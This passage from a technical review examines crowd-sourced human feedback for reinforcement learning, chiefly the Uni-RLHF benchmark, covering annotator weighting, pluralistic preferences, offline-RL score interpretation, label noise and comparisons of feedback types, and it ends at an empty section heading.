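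Labels can be useful even when agreement is low. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared scripted labels with those of a human crowd on three tasks in which a simulated robot stands, walks or runs. They found that the two kinds of label could lead to similar policies without agreeing strongly, possibly because many disagreements concern nearly equal clips, where either answer does little harm. A laboratory should therefore look at which queries people disagree on as well as how many.

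### Weighting annotators without an answer key

The simplest way to combine several workers' answers is a majority vote. It counts everyone equally, so three careless workers can outvote two careful ones. Uni-RLHF deals with careless workers by testing them against experts. Chhan and colleagues instead estimate each worker's reliability from how often they agree with the others.

Take five workers whose true accuracy is unknown to the researcher. Two are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree at different rates:

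| Pair of workers | How often they agree | Agreement minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong workers | 82% | 0.64 |
| One strong and one weak worker | 58% | 0.16 |
| Two weak workers | 52% | 0.04 |

The strong workers stand out because they agree with each other so often. Chhan and colleagues use the Spectral Meta-Learner, a method Parisi and colleagues published in 2014. It puts the numbers from the last column into a covariance matrix, a table with a row and a column for every worker. The weights come from the matrix's leading eigenvector, the list of numbers that best captures the shared pattern in the table. In this example, each strong worker gets about 2.4 times the weight of a weak one.

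Suppose both strong workers prefer clip A and all three weak workers prefer clip B. The majority vote chooses B, but the weighted vote chooses A by 4.8 to 3. A is the better choice because it is correct in 96% of such cases.

The method needs identifiers that connect each worker's answers, and workers who answer the same queries. Chhan and colleagues tested it on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, whose error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found in real people. Agents trained on the weighted answers usually did better than agents trained on majority votes or on any single person's answers. The advantage was clearest when some workers were much more accurate than others. Chhan and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they left out the two best and two worst of each method's ten training runs.

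Real crowds may break the assumption that mistakes are independent. If a camera angle makes a slow robot look fast, many workers will make the same mistake on the same clip. The software could then rate these workers as reliable because they often agree. A few queries with known answers would help detect this, so it makes sense to combine the method with a small validation set like Uni-RLHF's.

### Annotators with different aims

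Workers sometimes disagree because their preferences differ, not because one of them made a mistake. Suppose 70% of workers prefer a fast walk and 30% a slow one. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these answers best if the fast walk's total reward is 0.85 higher. An agent that maximizes this reward will always choose the fast walk, so the preference of the other 30% has no effect on its behaviour.

Parisi and colleagues showed that the eigenvector weights can also reveal a group that tries to push the result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues apply this to people who have a different goal. A worker who consistently disagrees with the majority can receive a negative weight, which counts their answers in reverse. This helps recover the majority's view, but a researcher who wants to serve both groups has to separate them and train a reward model for each. The method also assumes that most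 of the crowd shares one goal.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, May 2026) studies people who want different things but agree on safety. In the paper's model, each person's reward has a personal part and a shared penalty for unsafe behaviour. If the penalty is large enough, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. For trajectories of 10 timesteps with personal rewards between −1 and 1 per timestep, the personal totals can differ by at most 20, so a penalty above 20 is enough. An ordinary reward model trained on enough of these preferences will then also rank safe behaviour higher.

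The same reward model learns labelers' personal aims, especially if one group supplies most of the labels. Lin and Brown prove that when the group's share of the labels is above a threshold, the reward model ranks trajectories exactly as the group does. With five possible trajectories, a share of more than 80% is always enough, and a smaller share can be enough if the group sees large differences between the trajectories that others rank differently. In one experiment, the majority wanted a simulated agent to stand still while others wanted it to move, and the majority supplied ten times as much data. The reward model gave higher rewards to safe trajectories, but it gave too much reward to those that matched the majority's aim.

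A few very active workers could create the same imbalance in a crowd dataset. Workers in Uni-RLHF averaged 620 queries each, but the published description doesn't show whether everyone did about that many or ten people did most of the work. Worker identifiers would show how the queries were distributed.

In October 2026, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues proposed a way to separate crowd workers' different aims without worker identifiers, in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. Their method, P3L, represents each trajectory as a list of numbers learned by a network. For each answer, it subtracts the rejected trajectory's numbers from the preferred trajectory's. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences vary.

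Two cars could, for example, be scored on speed and on how well they keep to the right lane, with (0.9, 0.2) for the fast car and (0.4, 0.7) for the careful one. Subtracting the rejected car's scores from the preferred car's gives (0.5, −0.5) for someone who prefers the fast car and (−0.5, 0.5) for someone who prefers the careful one. These differences average to zero, so a single reward model fitted to both answers would learn nothing about the cars. P3L finds the line on which both differences lie and keeps its two directions as separate preferences. After a new user answers a few queries, the software gives more weight to the direction that fits the answers.

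Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on tasks with several separate rewards, such as speed, lane and collisions on a simulated highway. They report that it predicted users' preferences better than an earlier method that requires user identifiers. They also developed a version of P3L that uses identifiers when available. This version treats two trajectories that the same person preferred as similar, and contrasts them with one that someone else preferred.

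Researchers still can't tell from anonymous labels how many people hold each view, or whether two contradictory answers came from two people with different aims or one person who changed their mind. Filtering against expert answers can also remove a consistent minority along with the careless workers. In the driving tasks, a worker who always preferred a gentler ride to a faster one could have failed the validation questions, and no later method could recover that preference from the remaining labels.

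## Whether crowd labels train good agents

Yuan and colleagues tested whether agents trained on their crowd-labeled comparisons behave well. They compared these agents with others that learned from a scripted teacher's labels or directly from the hand-written reward.

### The experiment

The recordings of robots and mazes come from D4RL, a set of public datasets for offline learning. For each task, Yuan and colleagues followed the usual offline procedure. They fitted a reward model to the crowd's comparisons, used it to label the recordings, and trained a policy on the labelled recordings with one of three algorithms, IQL, CQL or TD3BC. They then ran each policy in the simulator and scored it with the hand-written reward.

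Each result is an average over three training runs with different random seeds. Scores are normalized so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

All three algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour because the recordings can't show where an untried action would lead. CQL lowers the estimated value of actions absent from the recordings. TD3BC penalizes the policy for departing from the recorded actions, and IQL estimates values only for actions in the recordings.

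Yuan and colleagues also tried two kinds of reward model. The simpler one is a small network that judges each timestep on its own. The other is a transformer based on the design by Kim and colleagues, which weights the timesteps and takes earlier events into account. With IQL and the simpler reward model, the averages were:

| Group | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
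| MuJoCo (walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah; 9 tasks) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| AntMaze (6 tasks) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Adroit robot hand (9 tasks) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

### Competitive with the hand-written reward

Yuan and colleagues describe the crowd results as competitive with the hand-written reward, which is fair for AntMaze but generous for MuJoCo and Adroit. In this table, the crowd-trained agents reach 90% of the hand-written reward's score on MuJoCo, 98% on AntMaze and 83% on Adroit. They score lower on all nine MuJoCo tasks, by 2 to 17 points, and higher on only four of the 24 tasks overall.

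The Adroit average depends heavily on one task. On the expert recordings of the hammer task, the crowd-trained agents scored 91.2 with a standard deviation of 62.3, while the agents trained on scripted labels scored 127.4. Two runs near 127 and one near 19 would produce the crowd-trained figures. This task accounts for almost all of the four-point gap between crowd and scripted labels, so the gap may come from a single failed run. The hammer task is also one of the three expert tasks missing from the list of labelled datasets.

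The results also depend on the algorithm. With TD3BC and the simpler reward model, crowd labels gave a MuJoCo average of 51.9, compared with 74.8 for scripted labels. With CQL on Adroit, crowd-trained agents averaged 40.2 and agents trained on the hand-written reward averaged 2.1, which is unexpectedly low, since that reward also determines the score. On the three expert datasets, agents trained on the hand-written reward scored about zero, while crowd-trained agents scored over 100. This suggests that CQL failed with the hand-written reward, so the comparison provides little evidence about the crowd labels.

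Some of the reference values are also unreliable. For the three walker tasks, the hand-written reward has the same scores under TD3BC as under IQL (80.91, 82.15 and 111.72), with the same standard deviations. The printed TD3BC average for MuJoCo is 76.45, but its rows average 76.05. Someone probably pasted the IQL values over the originals after calculating the average. A comparison of crowd labels with the hand-written reward under TD3BC should leave out the walker tasks until Yuan and colleagues correct the table. The duplicated values don't affect the IQL averages above.

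### Crowd labels against scripted ones

Yuan and colleagues also report that crowd labels compete with scripted ones in most environments and sometimes do significantly better, especially with CQL and TD3BC. Whether this is true depends on the reward model. The table shows the average score with crowd labels minus the average with scripted labels:

| Algorithm and group | Simpler reward model | Transformer |
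|---|---|---|
| IQL, MuJoCo | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| IQL, AntMaze | −3.0 | −1.6 |
| IQL, Adroit | −4.1 | −1.3 |
| CQL, MuJoCo | −0.8 | +3.6 |
| CQL, AntMaze | +7.8 | +4.6 |
| CQL, Adroit | −2.2 | +0.7 |
| TD3BC, MuJoCo | −22.9 | +8.4 |
| TD3BC, AntMaze | −4.6 | +3.8 |
| TD3BC, Adroit | −0.8 | +0.2 |

Crowd labels do worse in eight of the nine averages with the simpler reward model, but better in six of the nine with the transformer. These counts are only a rough guide, because many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The largest difference in the table, −22.9, becomes +8.4 with the same labels and the other reward model.

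Yuan and colleagues suggest that scripted teachers are short-sighted, while people can judge a clip as a whole. If so, a transformer would benefit more from human answers because it can represent such judgments. The results with CQL and TD3BC fit this explanation, but those with IQL don't.

They also claim that the transformer is more stable and scores higher on average with crowd labels. Its average is higher in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and group. With TD3BC on the walker's medium recordings, which come from a half-trained agent, it raises the score from 26.3 ± 13.5 to 84.1 ± 1.4. The exception is IQL on MuJoCo, where one task reverses the result. On Hopper's medium-replay recordings, which contain everything an agent stored while it was learning, the score falls from 87.1 to 22.7. The standard deviation is only 0.8, so all three runs failed similarly. Without this task,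 the transformer would lead by 74.9 to 71.6. A researcher collecting labels for a new task can't know whether it will be another exception, so it makes sense to train both reward models.

### The Atari results

For five Atari games, Yuan and colleagues used a version of CQL for discrete actions and a reward model that takes images. The scores are the games' own points:

| Game | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
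|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that crowd labels consistently outperformed scripted ones and came close to the hand-written reward. Agents trained on crowd labels did average higher scores than those trained on scripted labels in every game, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference is much smaller than the standard deviations. The gains are larger in Breakout and Qbert, but in Breakout the crowd-trained agents still scored less than half as many points as those trained on the game's own score.

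The gap between 3.0 and 33.5 in Breakout is surprising because the crowd's instructions matched the scripted teacher's rule, which is to prefer the clip with the higher score. One possible explanation is that the clips last only two seconds, so in many of them the ball may not hit a brick. A scripted teacher that only counts points would rate a pair of such clips as a tie, but a person can see that one player is about to miss the ball. Yuan and colleagues similarly suggest that people notice details that a simple score leaves out. Comparing the two sets of labels on clips without points could test this.

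### Why a good score may not require good labels

All these comparisons assume that an agent's score depends on the quality of its reward. The main objection to the benchmark is that this assumption often fails offline. The argument has four steps:

1. Yuan and colleagues infer that the crowd labels are good mainly from the scores of the agents trained on them.
2. Offline algorithms discourage the policy from leaving the recorded behaviour, whatever the reward.
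3. In many D4RL datasets, a policy that stays within the recorded behaviour for a whole run already scores well.
4. In those datasets, an agent can therefore score well even if its reward model has learned nothing from the labels.

The first premise describes what the benchmark measures, and the second is true by design. The disagreement is about how many datasets the third premise applies to.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on deliberately wrong rewards. They set every reward to zero, drew each one at random between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, including IQL and CQL, on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks. Many of the agents performed well, and on some datasets they beat agents trained on the true reward.

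This can happen in Hopper, for example, where a recording of the one-legged robot stops when it falls. If every recorded timestep has a reward of zero, the rewards don't distinguish one recorded action from another, but the algorithm still assigns a lower value to anything that leads outside the recordings. Falling leads outside them, because no recording continues after a fall. The policy therefore learns to stay upright without being rewarded for it. In Hopper's medium recordings, the score is almost proportional to how long the robot stays up, so a policy that merely avoids falling scores well.

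Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct", and prove that it leads to good behaviour if two conditions hold. The algorithm must be pessimistic enough about unrecorded behaviour, and every policy that stays within the recordings must be nearly optimal for the task. The second condition explains why the effect varies so much between datasets:

| Recordings | Results with wrong rewards | Reason |
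|---|---|---|
| Medium, Hopper and walker | Often good with the most pessimistic algorithms, sometimes good with IQL | Runs that last longer score higher |
| Expert, walker and HalfCheetah | Expert level with all five algorithms | The recordings contain little except good behaviour |
| Medium-replay, Hopper and walker | Generally worse than with the true reward | A robot can stay upright in many ways, some of them slow |
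| HalfCheetah without expert-only data | At best about as good as imitation in most cases | Every run lasts 1,000 timesteps, so avoiding a fall gains nothing |

Other researchers had noticed the problem earlier. Before testing its own method, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) screened D4RL for tasks where a zero or constant reward doesn't give good results. Li and colleagues credit *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) with observing a similar robustness to wrong rewards without fully explaining it.

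For Atari, Yuan and colleagues chose the medium recordings because an agent can succeed on the expert ones by imitation, without learning a reward. But their Adroit average includes three expert datasets, which supply 71% of the crowd-trained agents' total score under IQL. Without them, the averages are 28.6 for the hand-written reward, 19.3 for scripted labels and 21.1 for crowd labels. Almost all of the remaining points come from the pen task, because the agents barely learned to open the door or use the hammer.

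### Human labels with added mistakes

If the labels hardly matter on some datasets, then damaging them should hardly matter either. Rajaram and colleagues provide such a test with human labels collected by Kim and colleagues for the same D4RL tasks. They reversed some of the answers, fitted Kim and colleagues' transformer to the result, and trained policies with IQL. They also measured how closely the learned reward followed the hand-written one, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

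| Answers reversed | Walker, medium-expert: correlation | Score | Hopper, medium-replay: correlation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 109.7 | 0.04 | 74.5 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 109.9 | 0.08 | 86.3 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 109.4 | 0.03 | 49.8 |
| 40% | −0.14 | 93.7 | −0.04 | 58.7 |

The walker's recordings mix half-trained and expert runs. With a fifth of the answers reversed, the learned reward was almost unrelated to the hand-written one, yet the score didn't change. Judged by score alone, the damaged labels would have seemed as good as the originals. Even with 40% of the answers reversed, the agents scored 93.7. The damage is easier to see on Hopper's medium-replay recordings, as expected from Li and colleagues' results.

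The Hopper scores are also noisy. Reversing answers presumably doesn't improve the labels, but the score rose from 74.5 to 86.3 when Rajaram and colleagues reversed a tenth of the answers. Each score is an average of eight runs, more than twice as many as in the Uni-RLHF benchmark.

Correlation at single timesteps is also an imperfect measure, because a reward model can rank whole segments correctly while giving the reward to different timesteps than the formula does. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that on data with many expert runs, a reward learned from comparisons may train a policy better than the environment's own reward, which could also explain good scores with low correlation. Their results can't rule this out for the original labels, but it is a less plausible explanation for the scores with 20% or 40% of the answers reversed.

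### Which benchmark results hold up

The objection doesn't affect all of Uni-RLHF's results equally. Of the nine MuJoCo tasks, Li and colleagues' findings suggest that the reward matters most on five: the three HalfCheetah tasks and the medium-replay recordings of Hopper and the walker. The IQL results with the simpler reward model can be split accordingly:

| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
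|---|---|---|---|
| Five where the reward should matter more | 73.4 | 64.2 | 65.3 |
| Four where it should matter less | 91.9 | 85.8 | 83.2 |

The crowd-trained agents scored about eight points below those trained with the hand-written reward on the first five tasks, and about nine points below on the other four. If the crowd labels contained little information, the gap on the first five tasks should have been much larger. HalfCheetah's medium-expert recordings are a particularly useful test because their runs score from 0 to nearly 100, and Li and colleagues found that policies got worse as the reward became less accurate. The crowd-trained agents scored 91.0 on this test, close to the 94.7 with the hand-written reward.

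CQL's results are further evidence for the labels. Li and colleagues found that CQL trained with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the walker, except on the expert recordings. With crowd labels, it scored 76.0 on the walker's medium recordings, compared with 80.8 with the hand-written reward. The two experiments aren't identical, since in the wrong-reward training Li and colleagues removed the timesteps at which the robot fell, but CQL would still be unlikely to reach 76 with an uninformative reward model.

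The strong IQL results are harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues single out IQL for its high and consistent performance across their crowd datasets, but Li and colleagues found it less sensitive to wrong rewards than CQL, so some of this consistency may come from low sensitivity to the labels. The TD3BC results with the transformer also call for caution, because on Hopper's medium recordings, crowd-trained agents scored 99.4, while those trained on the hand-written reward scored only 60.4. A better understanding of the task can't fully explain this 39-point lead, since the scores are measured with the hand-written reward. In Li and colleagues' study, these recordings also showed the strongest link between staying upright and scoring well.

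No similar split is possible for AntMaze, because Li and colleagues' main D4RL experiments cover only Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Rajaram and colleagues left AntMaze out of their tests because of a critical bug reported in the DPPO paper. Anyone relying on Uni-RLHF's AntMaze scores should first check whether the bug affects them.

### The missing control

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers train each offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the right one. They combine the results into a single number, which they call the estimated positive bias. It divides the best possible return by the gap between that return and the worst result with zero, random or negated rewards:

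bias = best return / (best return − worst return with a wrong reward)

If an expert scores 100 and the worst agent trained on a wrong reward scores 80, the bias is 100 / (100 − 80) = 5. If the worst agent scores 20, the bias is 1.25, and the dataset is a much better test of the labels. If the worst agent matches the expert, the bias is infinite. Li and colleagues found this with one of their algorithms on the expert recordings of Hopper and the walker.

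Yuan and colleagues report no agents trained on wrong rewards. Training such agents on all 24 robot and maze tasks, with three wrong rewards and three seeds, would take 216 runs per algorithm. Other researchers could do this without annotators or access to the crowd labels.

Another solution is to build datasets in which the reward matters. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces an offline dataset for this purpose. Its method, LiRE, combines answers of "better", "worse" or "equal" into a ranked list of trajectories and learns the reward from the list. The paper reports that LiRE outperformed methods based on separate pairs, even with less feedback. The dataset could also help test crowd labels, because agents trained on good labels should get clearly different scores from agents trained on bad ones.

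### Scoring people by the formula they replace

A second objection concerns the score. Human labels are useful because a hand-written reward misses some of what people want. If the labels capture what the reward misses, an agent that follows them may score lower as a result.

The walker's reward formula gives about four points per timestep to a robot that limps at 3 m/s and about three to one that walks normally at 2 m/s. Uni-RLHF instructed workers to prefer the normal walk. An agent that learned this preference perfectly would score about a quarter less than the limping one, and anyone judging the labels by benchmark score would mistake the difference for a fault in the labels.

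Yuan and colleagues list as an open problem that they still evaluate agents with predefined rewards, which may not exist in a real application. They also use predefined rewards to check their reward models, plotting the learned rewards against the hand-written ones for four MuJoCo tasks and reporting a strong correlation. This is good evidence that the labels contain the information in the hand-written rewards, but it can't show whether they contain anything more.

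A small user study suggests that human preferences can conflict with a hand-written reward. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The volunteers answered 400 queries during training and saw the total hand-written reward above each clip as a reference for doubtful cases. Cao and colleagues show one pair of clips and report that, in cases like it, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total. A movement can earn a high reward and still look clumsy or indirect to a person. The reward formula for this task measures how close the hand is to the handle and how close the handle is to its target, but it has no term for how smoothly the arm moves.

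The volunteers chose these clips even though they could see totals that favored the others. But Cao and colleagues illustrate only one such comparison and don't report how often this happened. Merk and colleagues measured such conflicts more clearly in their drone study, where a single annotator's choices matched the formula on 60.7% of pairs.

The two objections make benchmark scores hard to interpret, because a high score may come from the recordings and a low one may mean that the agent has learned what people wanted. The eight-point gap between crowd labels and the hand-written reward on MuJoCo could reflect workers' mistakes, their preference for a normal gait, or both. But scripted labels, which involve neither, show a gap of the same size. This suggests that much of the gap comes from learning a reward from a limited number of comparisons.

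### Driving success

The driving tasks avoid part of the second problem because Yuan and colleagues scored them by success rate:

| Scenario | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Left turn at an intersection | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Straight road with aggressive traffic | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

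The hand-written reward has eight parts, which Yuan and colleagues adjusted repeatedly. It adds points for distance travelled, being in the right lane and reaching or approaching the goal, and subtracts points for collisions, mistakes, lane changes and time. One part looks wrong as printed, because a car that ends its run near the goal without reaching it receives its distance to the goal divided by five. Stopping 20 metres short therefore earns four points, while stopping 5 metres short earns only one. This may be a misprint, but it shows how easily errors get into a complicated formula.

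Crowd labels gave their best result on the left turn. Agents that learned from the hand-written reward formula, either directly or through a scripted teacher, succeeded about half the time. Crowd-trained agents succeeded in 70% of runs, and the standard deviations are only 0.03. In one example, the crowd-trained car waits behind a slower vehicle, while the car trained on the formula drives into it. The crowd's instructions put finishing and avoiding a collision ahead of speed, so the labels may have reflected the aim of the task more clearly than the formula did.

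Yuan and colleagues also describe the crowd-trained drivers as more conservative and rule-following. The average speeds, 12.2 and 12.4 metres per second, differ little, and the whole difference comes from the ordinary straight road. The comfort scores, which are based on how abruptly the car changes its acceleration, are too close to support the claim.

The first objection still applies to driving. For each scenario, Yuan and colleagues recorded 800 trajectories from an agent that succeeded 40% to 80% of the time and 200 from one that succeeded at least 95% of the time. Between 51% and 84% of the recorded trajectories should therefore be successful. The crowd-trained agents' success rates all fall within this range, so an agent that simply copied the recordings might have done about as well. The crowd labels did have an advantage over the formula on the left turn, but Yuan and colleagues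 don't report results for a copying agent, so it isn't clear how much the labels improved on the recordings.

### Behaviour that people judge directly

Neither objection applies to the front flips that Yuan and colleagues taught the walker with 200 answers. They used no hand-written score, and the agent learned online, without a fixed set of good recordings to stay close to. An agent that ignored the answers would have had no reason to do several flips in a row. But the evidence is limited to two demonstrations.

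People can also judge the finished agents. In a blind test of a walker trained on attribute feedback, Yuan and colleagues showed five evaluators three videos, each with a different target for how human-like its movement should look. All five correctly chose the most human-like video, and four correctly chose the least human-like. The chance of all five guessing the most human-like video correctly is 1 in 243, so guessing is an unlikely explanation. However, everyone judged the same three videos, so the test covers very little of the agent's behaviour.

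Yuan and colleagues could apply the same method to their main benchmark. New evaluators would watch pairs of clips, one of an agent trained on crowd labels and one of an agent trained on the hand-written reward, and choose the better walk without knowing which was which. If they preferred the crowd-trained walker despite its lower score, that would suggest the labels captured good walking better than the hand-written reward did.

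## What ratings, corrections and other feedback add to comparisons

Uni-RLHF's main benchmark uses only comparisons, so it can't show whether a laboratory gains anything from a toolkit that also accepts ratings, corrections or marked key moments. For each extra type of feedback, somebody has to build the controls, write the instructions and teach annotators to use them.

### Six types from a simulated person

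In their 2025 experiments, Metz and colleagues compared six feedback types in ten environments: six simulated robots (including the walker), one robot-arm task and three highway-driving tasks. A program stood in for the person and produced 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type:

| Type | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Graded segments of up to 50 timesteps from 1 to 10 by their total reward |
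| Comparison | Picked the segment with the higher total, leaving out pairs with similar totals |
| Correction | Let expert agents replay the segment from its first state, and kept the best attempt if it earned more |
| Demonstration | Took the experts' segment without the original |
| Description | Sorted similar states and actions into 10,000 clusters and gave each cluster its average reward |
| Descriptive preference | Picked the cluster with the higher average reward |

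Metz and colleagues fitted a separate reward model to each type of feedback and trained agents on each model. In three environments, some types produced agents as good as the experts. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. The two descriptive types generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did better in Swimmer. Metz and colleagues conclude that comparisons don't deserve their reputation as the best kind of feedback.

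The simulated descriptions come close to copying the reward function, so their success needs a caveat. The segments contain up to 500,000 timesteps, grouped into 10,000 clusters of about 50 similar timesteps each, and the reward model receives the exact average reward of each cluster. A rating also covers about 50 timesteps, but these can differ widely, and their total reward is reduced to one of ten grades. A real annotator describing a cluster would have to score the average of many poses, which may not be a pose the robot can take. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting real descriptions is difficult.

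The amount of feedback also matters. Uni-RLHF has 2,000 crowd queries for most tasks, a fifth of what the simulation used. When Metz and colleagues reduced the amount, performance fell relatively little with comparisons and noticeably more with ratings and descriptions. They caution that they drew the smaller sets from the full one. A researcher collecting little feedback from the start would instead sort the same behaviour into fewer, larger clusters, which might work better.

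An accurate reward model didn't guarantee a good agent. In Ant, the learned rewards followed the true reward closely, but the agents performed poorly. In Humanoid, agents came near expert level with rewards that followed the true reward less closely, especially those learned from demonstrations. The tendency to stay close to recorded behaviour, which complicates offline benchmarks, doesn't explain the result because these agents could explore freely.

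### Simulated mistakes

Metz and colleagues also added errors to every type of feedback, using the same noise level for each. At a level of 0.1, a rating typically shifts by about one point. For comparisons, the program adds noise to the two totals and picks again, so the decisions it reverses are mostly close ones. For demonstrations, it adds noise to the recorded states and actions without rerunning the simulator, so the result may be a movement that no robot could make.

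Reward models trained on descriptions were the most stable under noise, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. The agents were often surprisingly robust, and moderate noise even improved some of them, particularly those trained with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that noise keeps the reward model from giving too much weight to small differences within nearly equal pairs.

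The simulation assumes comparable noise for all six feedback types, so a laboratory choosing between them also needs to know how often people make mistakes with each one. If people are twice as erratic with ratings as with comparisons, a method that tolerates noisy ratings may still do worse. Metz and colleagues also note that their scheme may underestimate human error, since real annotators misclick and misunderstand.

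The simulation also leaves out a possible benefit of mixing feedback types, because all six derive from one reward formula or from experts trained on it. With people, corrections might show that someone wants smoother movement even when their ratings don't.

### The rationality coefficient

The reliability factor β in the extended Bradley-Terry formula, often called the rationality coefficient, also sets how strongly each answer changes the reward model. (Metz and colleagues also call their noise level β, but there a higher value means more errors.) For two segments with predicted totals of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, β changes the loss as follows:

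| β | Probability of choosing A | Loss if the person chose A | Loss if the person chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Setting β = 3 assumes the person is rarely wrong, so a choice of B pushes the predicted totals towards each other about four times as strongly as with β = 1.

If all the feedback is of one type, a wrong β does little harm. For example, if people choose A over B 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap between their total rewards is 1.0 with β = 1 and 0.33 with β = 3. A has the higher total either way, and researchers usually rescale the rewards before training.

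The value of β matters when different types of feedback conflict. Suppose a comparison favours A, but a correction, converted into a comparison of the same two segments, favours B. If β is 1 for both, the best fit is a tie. If β is 3 for comparisons and 1 for corrections, the best fit puts A ahead by 0.45. Swapping the two values puts B ahead by the same amount, so a researcher's guess at these values may determine which behaviour the agent learns.

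Ghosal and colleagues measure β instead of guessing it, using a calibration phase on a task whose true reward is known. For pairs whose true rewards differ by 1.0, β is the natural logarithm of the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. If a person gets 80 of 100 right, β is ln(80/20) = 1.39. The estimate is imprecise with few questions. With 10 questions, 8 right answers also give 1.39, but 9 give 2.20 and 10 give infinity.

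Calibration has two further limits. It relies on a task with a known reward, which doesn't need human feedback, and people may be less reliable on the real task. It also treats any departure from the reward formula as a mistake. The annotator in the drone study by Merk and colleagues, who often disagreed with the formula, would get a low β even if they had applied their own standard perfectly consistently.

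In their RLHF-Blender paper, Metz and colleagues list personality, knowledge and mental effort as influences on feedback quality, along with the feedback type, the task and the stage of training. Researchers can only partly separate the effects of personality, knowledge and mental effort. For example, someone with little tolerance for frustration might answer less carefully when the agent doesn't improve. Metz and colleagues cite a study by Koert and colleagues in which 20 people taught a robot in a simulated kitchen and a sorting task. The human input helped the robot, but some feedback types were not intuitive, and ignoring people's feedback could frustrate them. A single β per feedback type would not capture changes in how carefully someone answers during a session.

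### Combining several types

The simplest way to combine feedback types is to average the reward models' predictions, which doesn't require β. Metz and colleagues did this in their 2025 experiments, after rescaling the predictions of the six reward models to a common range. The combination matched the best single type with HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, but with the walker it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse.

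Metz and colleagues also tried giving more weight to reward models whose predictions seemed more certain. Each model consists of several overlapping networks, and its weight is one divided by the spread of their predictions. If one model predicts 1.0 with a spread of 0.1 and another predicts 0.0 with a spread of 0.4, the weights are 10 and 2.5, and the combined reward is 0.8 instead of the unweighted average of 0.5. But networks trained on the same biased feedback can all make the same wrong prediction. Metz and colleagues suspect that their measure of uncertainty was poorly calibrated.

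An earlier trial on HalfCheetah suggests that the choice of feedback types matters more than their number. Corrections were the weakest type in that trial, and every pair that excluded them produced better agents than either type in the pair alone. Combinations of three types also did much better without corrections. A laboratory that already has comparisons may therefore gain from a second type, but adding every type a toolkit supports could make the agent worse.

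### Keypoints and attributes from people

Yuan and colleagues tested two other types with real annotators. In the keypoint experiment, people marked the decisive moments in recordings of an agent crossing a maze, and the agent used the predicted keypoints as intermediate goals. The normalized scores, averaged over three runs, rose in both mazes:

| Maze | Without keypoints | With keypoints |
|---|---|---|
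| Medium | 59.5 ± 36.3 | 131.7 ± 33.3 |
| Large | 97.1 ± 25.4 | 150.6 ± 60.2 |

The gain in the medium maze is twice the standard deviation of either group, which is encouraging for three runs. In the large maze, the runs with keypoints vary by more than the gain. Yuan and colleagues didn't test intermediate goals picked by a program, such as every fiftieth state of a successful run, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from human judgment rather than from having intermediate goals at all.

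The experiment also doesn't show that keypoints are better than comparisons. The agents appear to have learned from the maze's own reward in both conditions, so the keypoints helped them find a goal that the reward already defined. A researcher without a reward function would still need comparisons or ratings.

Attribute feedback lets a researcher change the agent's style after training, which ordinary comparisons can't do. Yuan and colleagues trained one walker with the target attributes as an extra input, then ran it for 1,000 timesteps and changed the targets every 200. The speed target went from 0.1 to 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 and back to 1.0, while the target for torso height followed a different sequence. The measured speed and height changed accordingly. In the blind test of human-likeness with five evaluators, the three videos had targets of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0.

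Sensors can measure speed and height, so a programmer could have written rewards for them. The labels matter most for human-likeness, and the evidence for it is those three videos.

Attributes save work only if a researcher wants several styles. Uni-RLHF usually uses 2,000 comparisons per task, so the 20,000 attribute answers would be enough to train ten separate walkers. But an annotator answers five questions about each pair of clips, so those answers come from only 4,000 pairs, enough to train two separate walkers. If watching the clips takes most of the time, attributes save work from the third style on.

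### Comparing groups of clips

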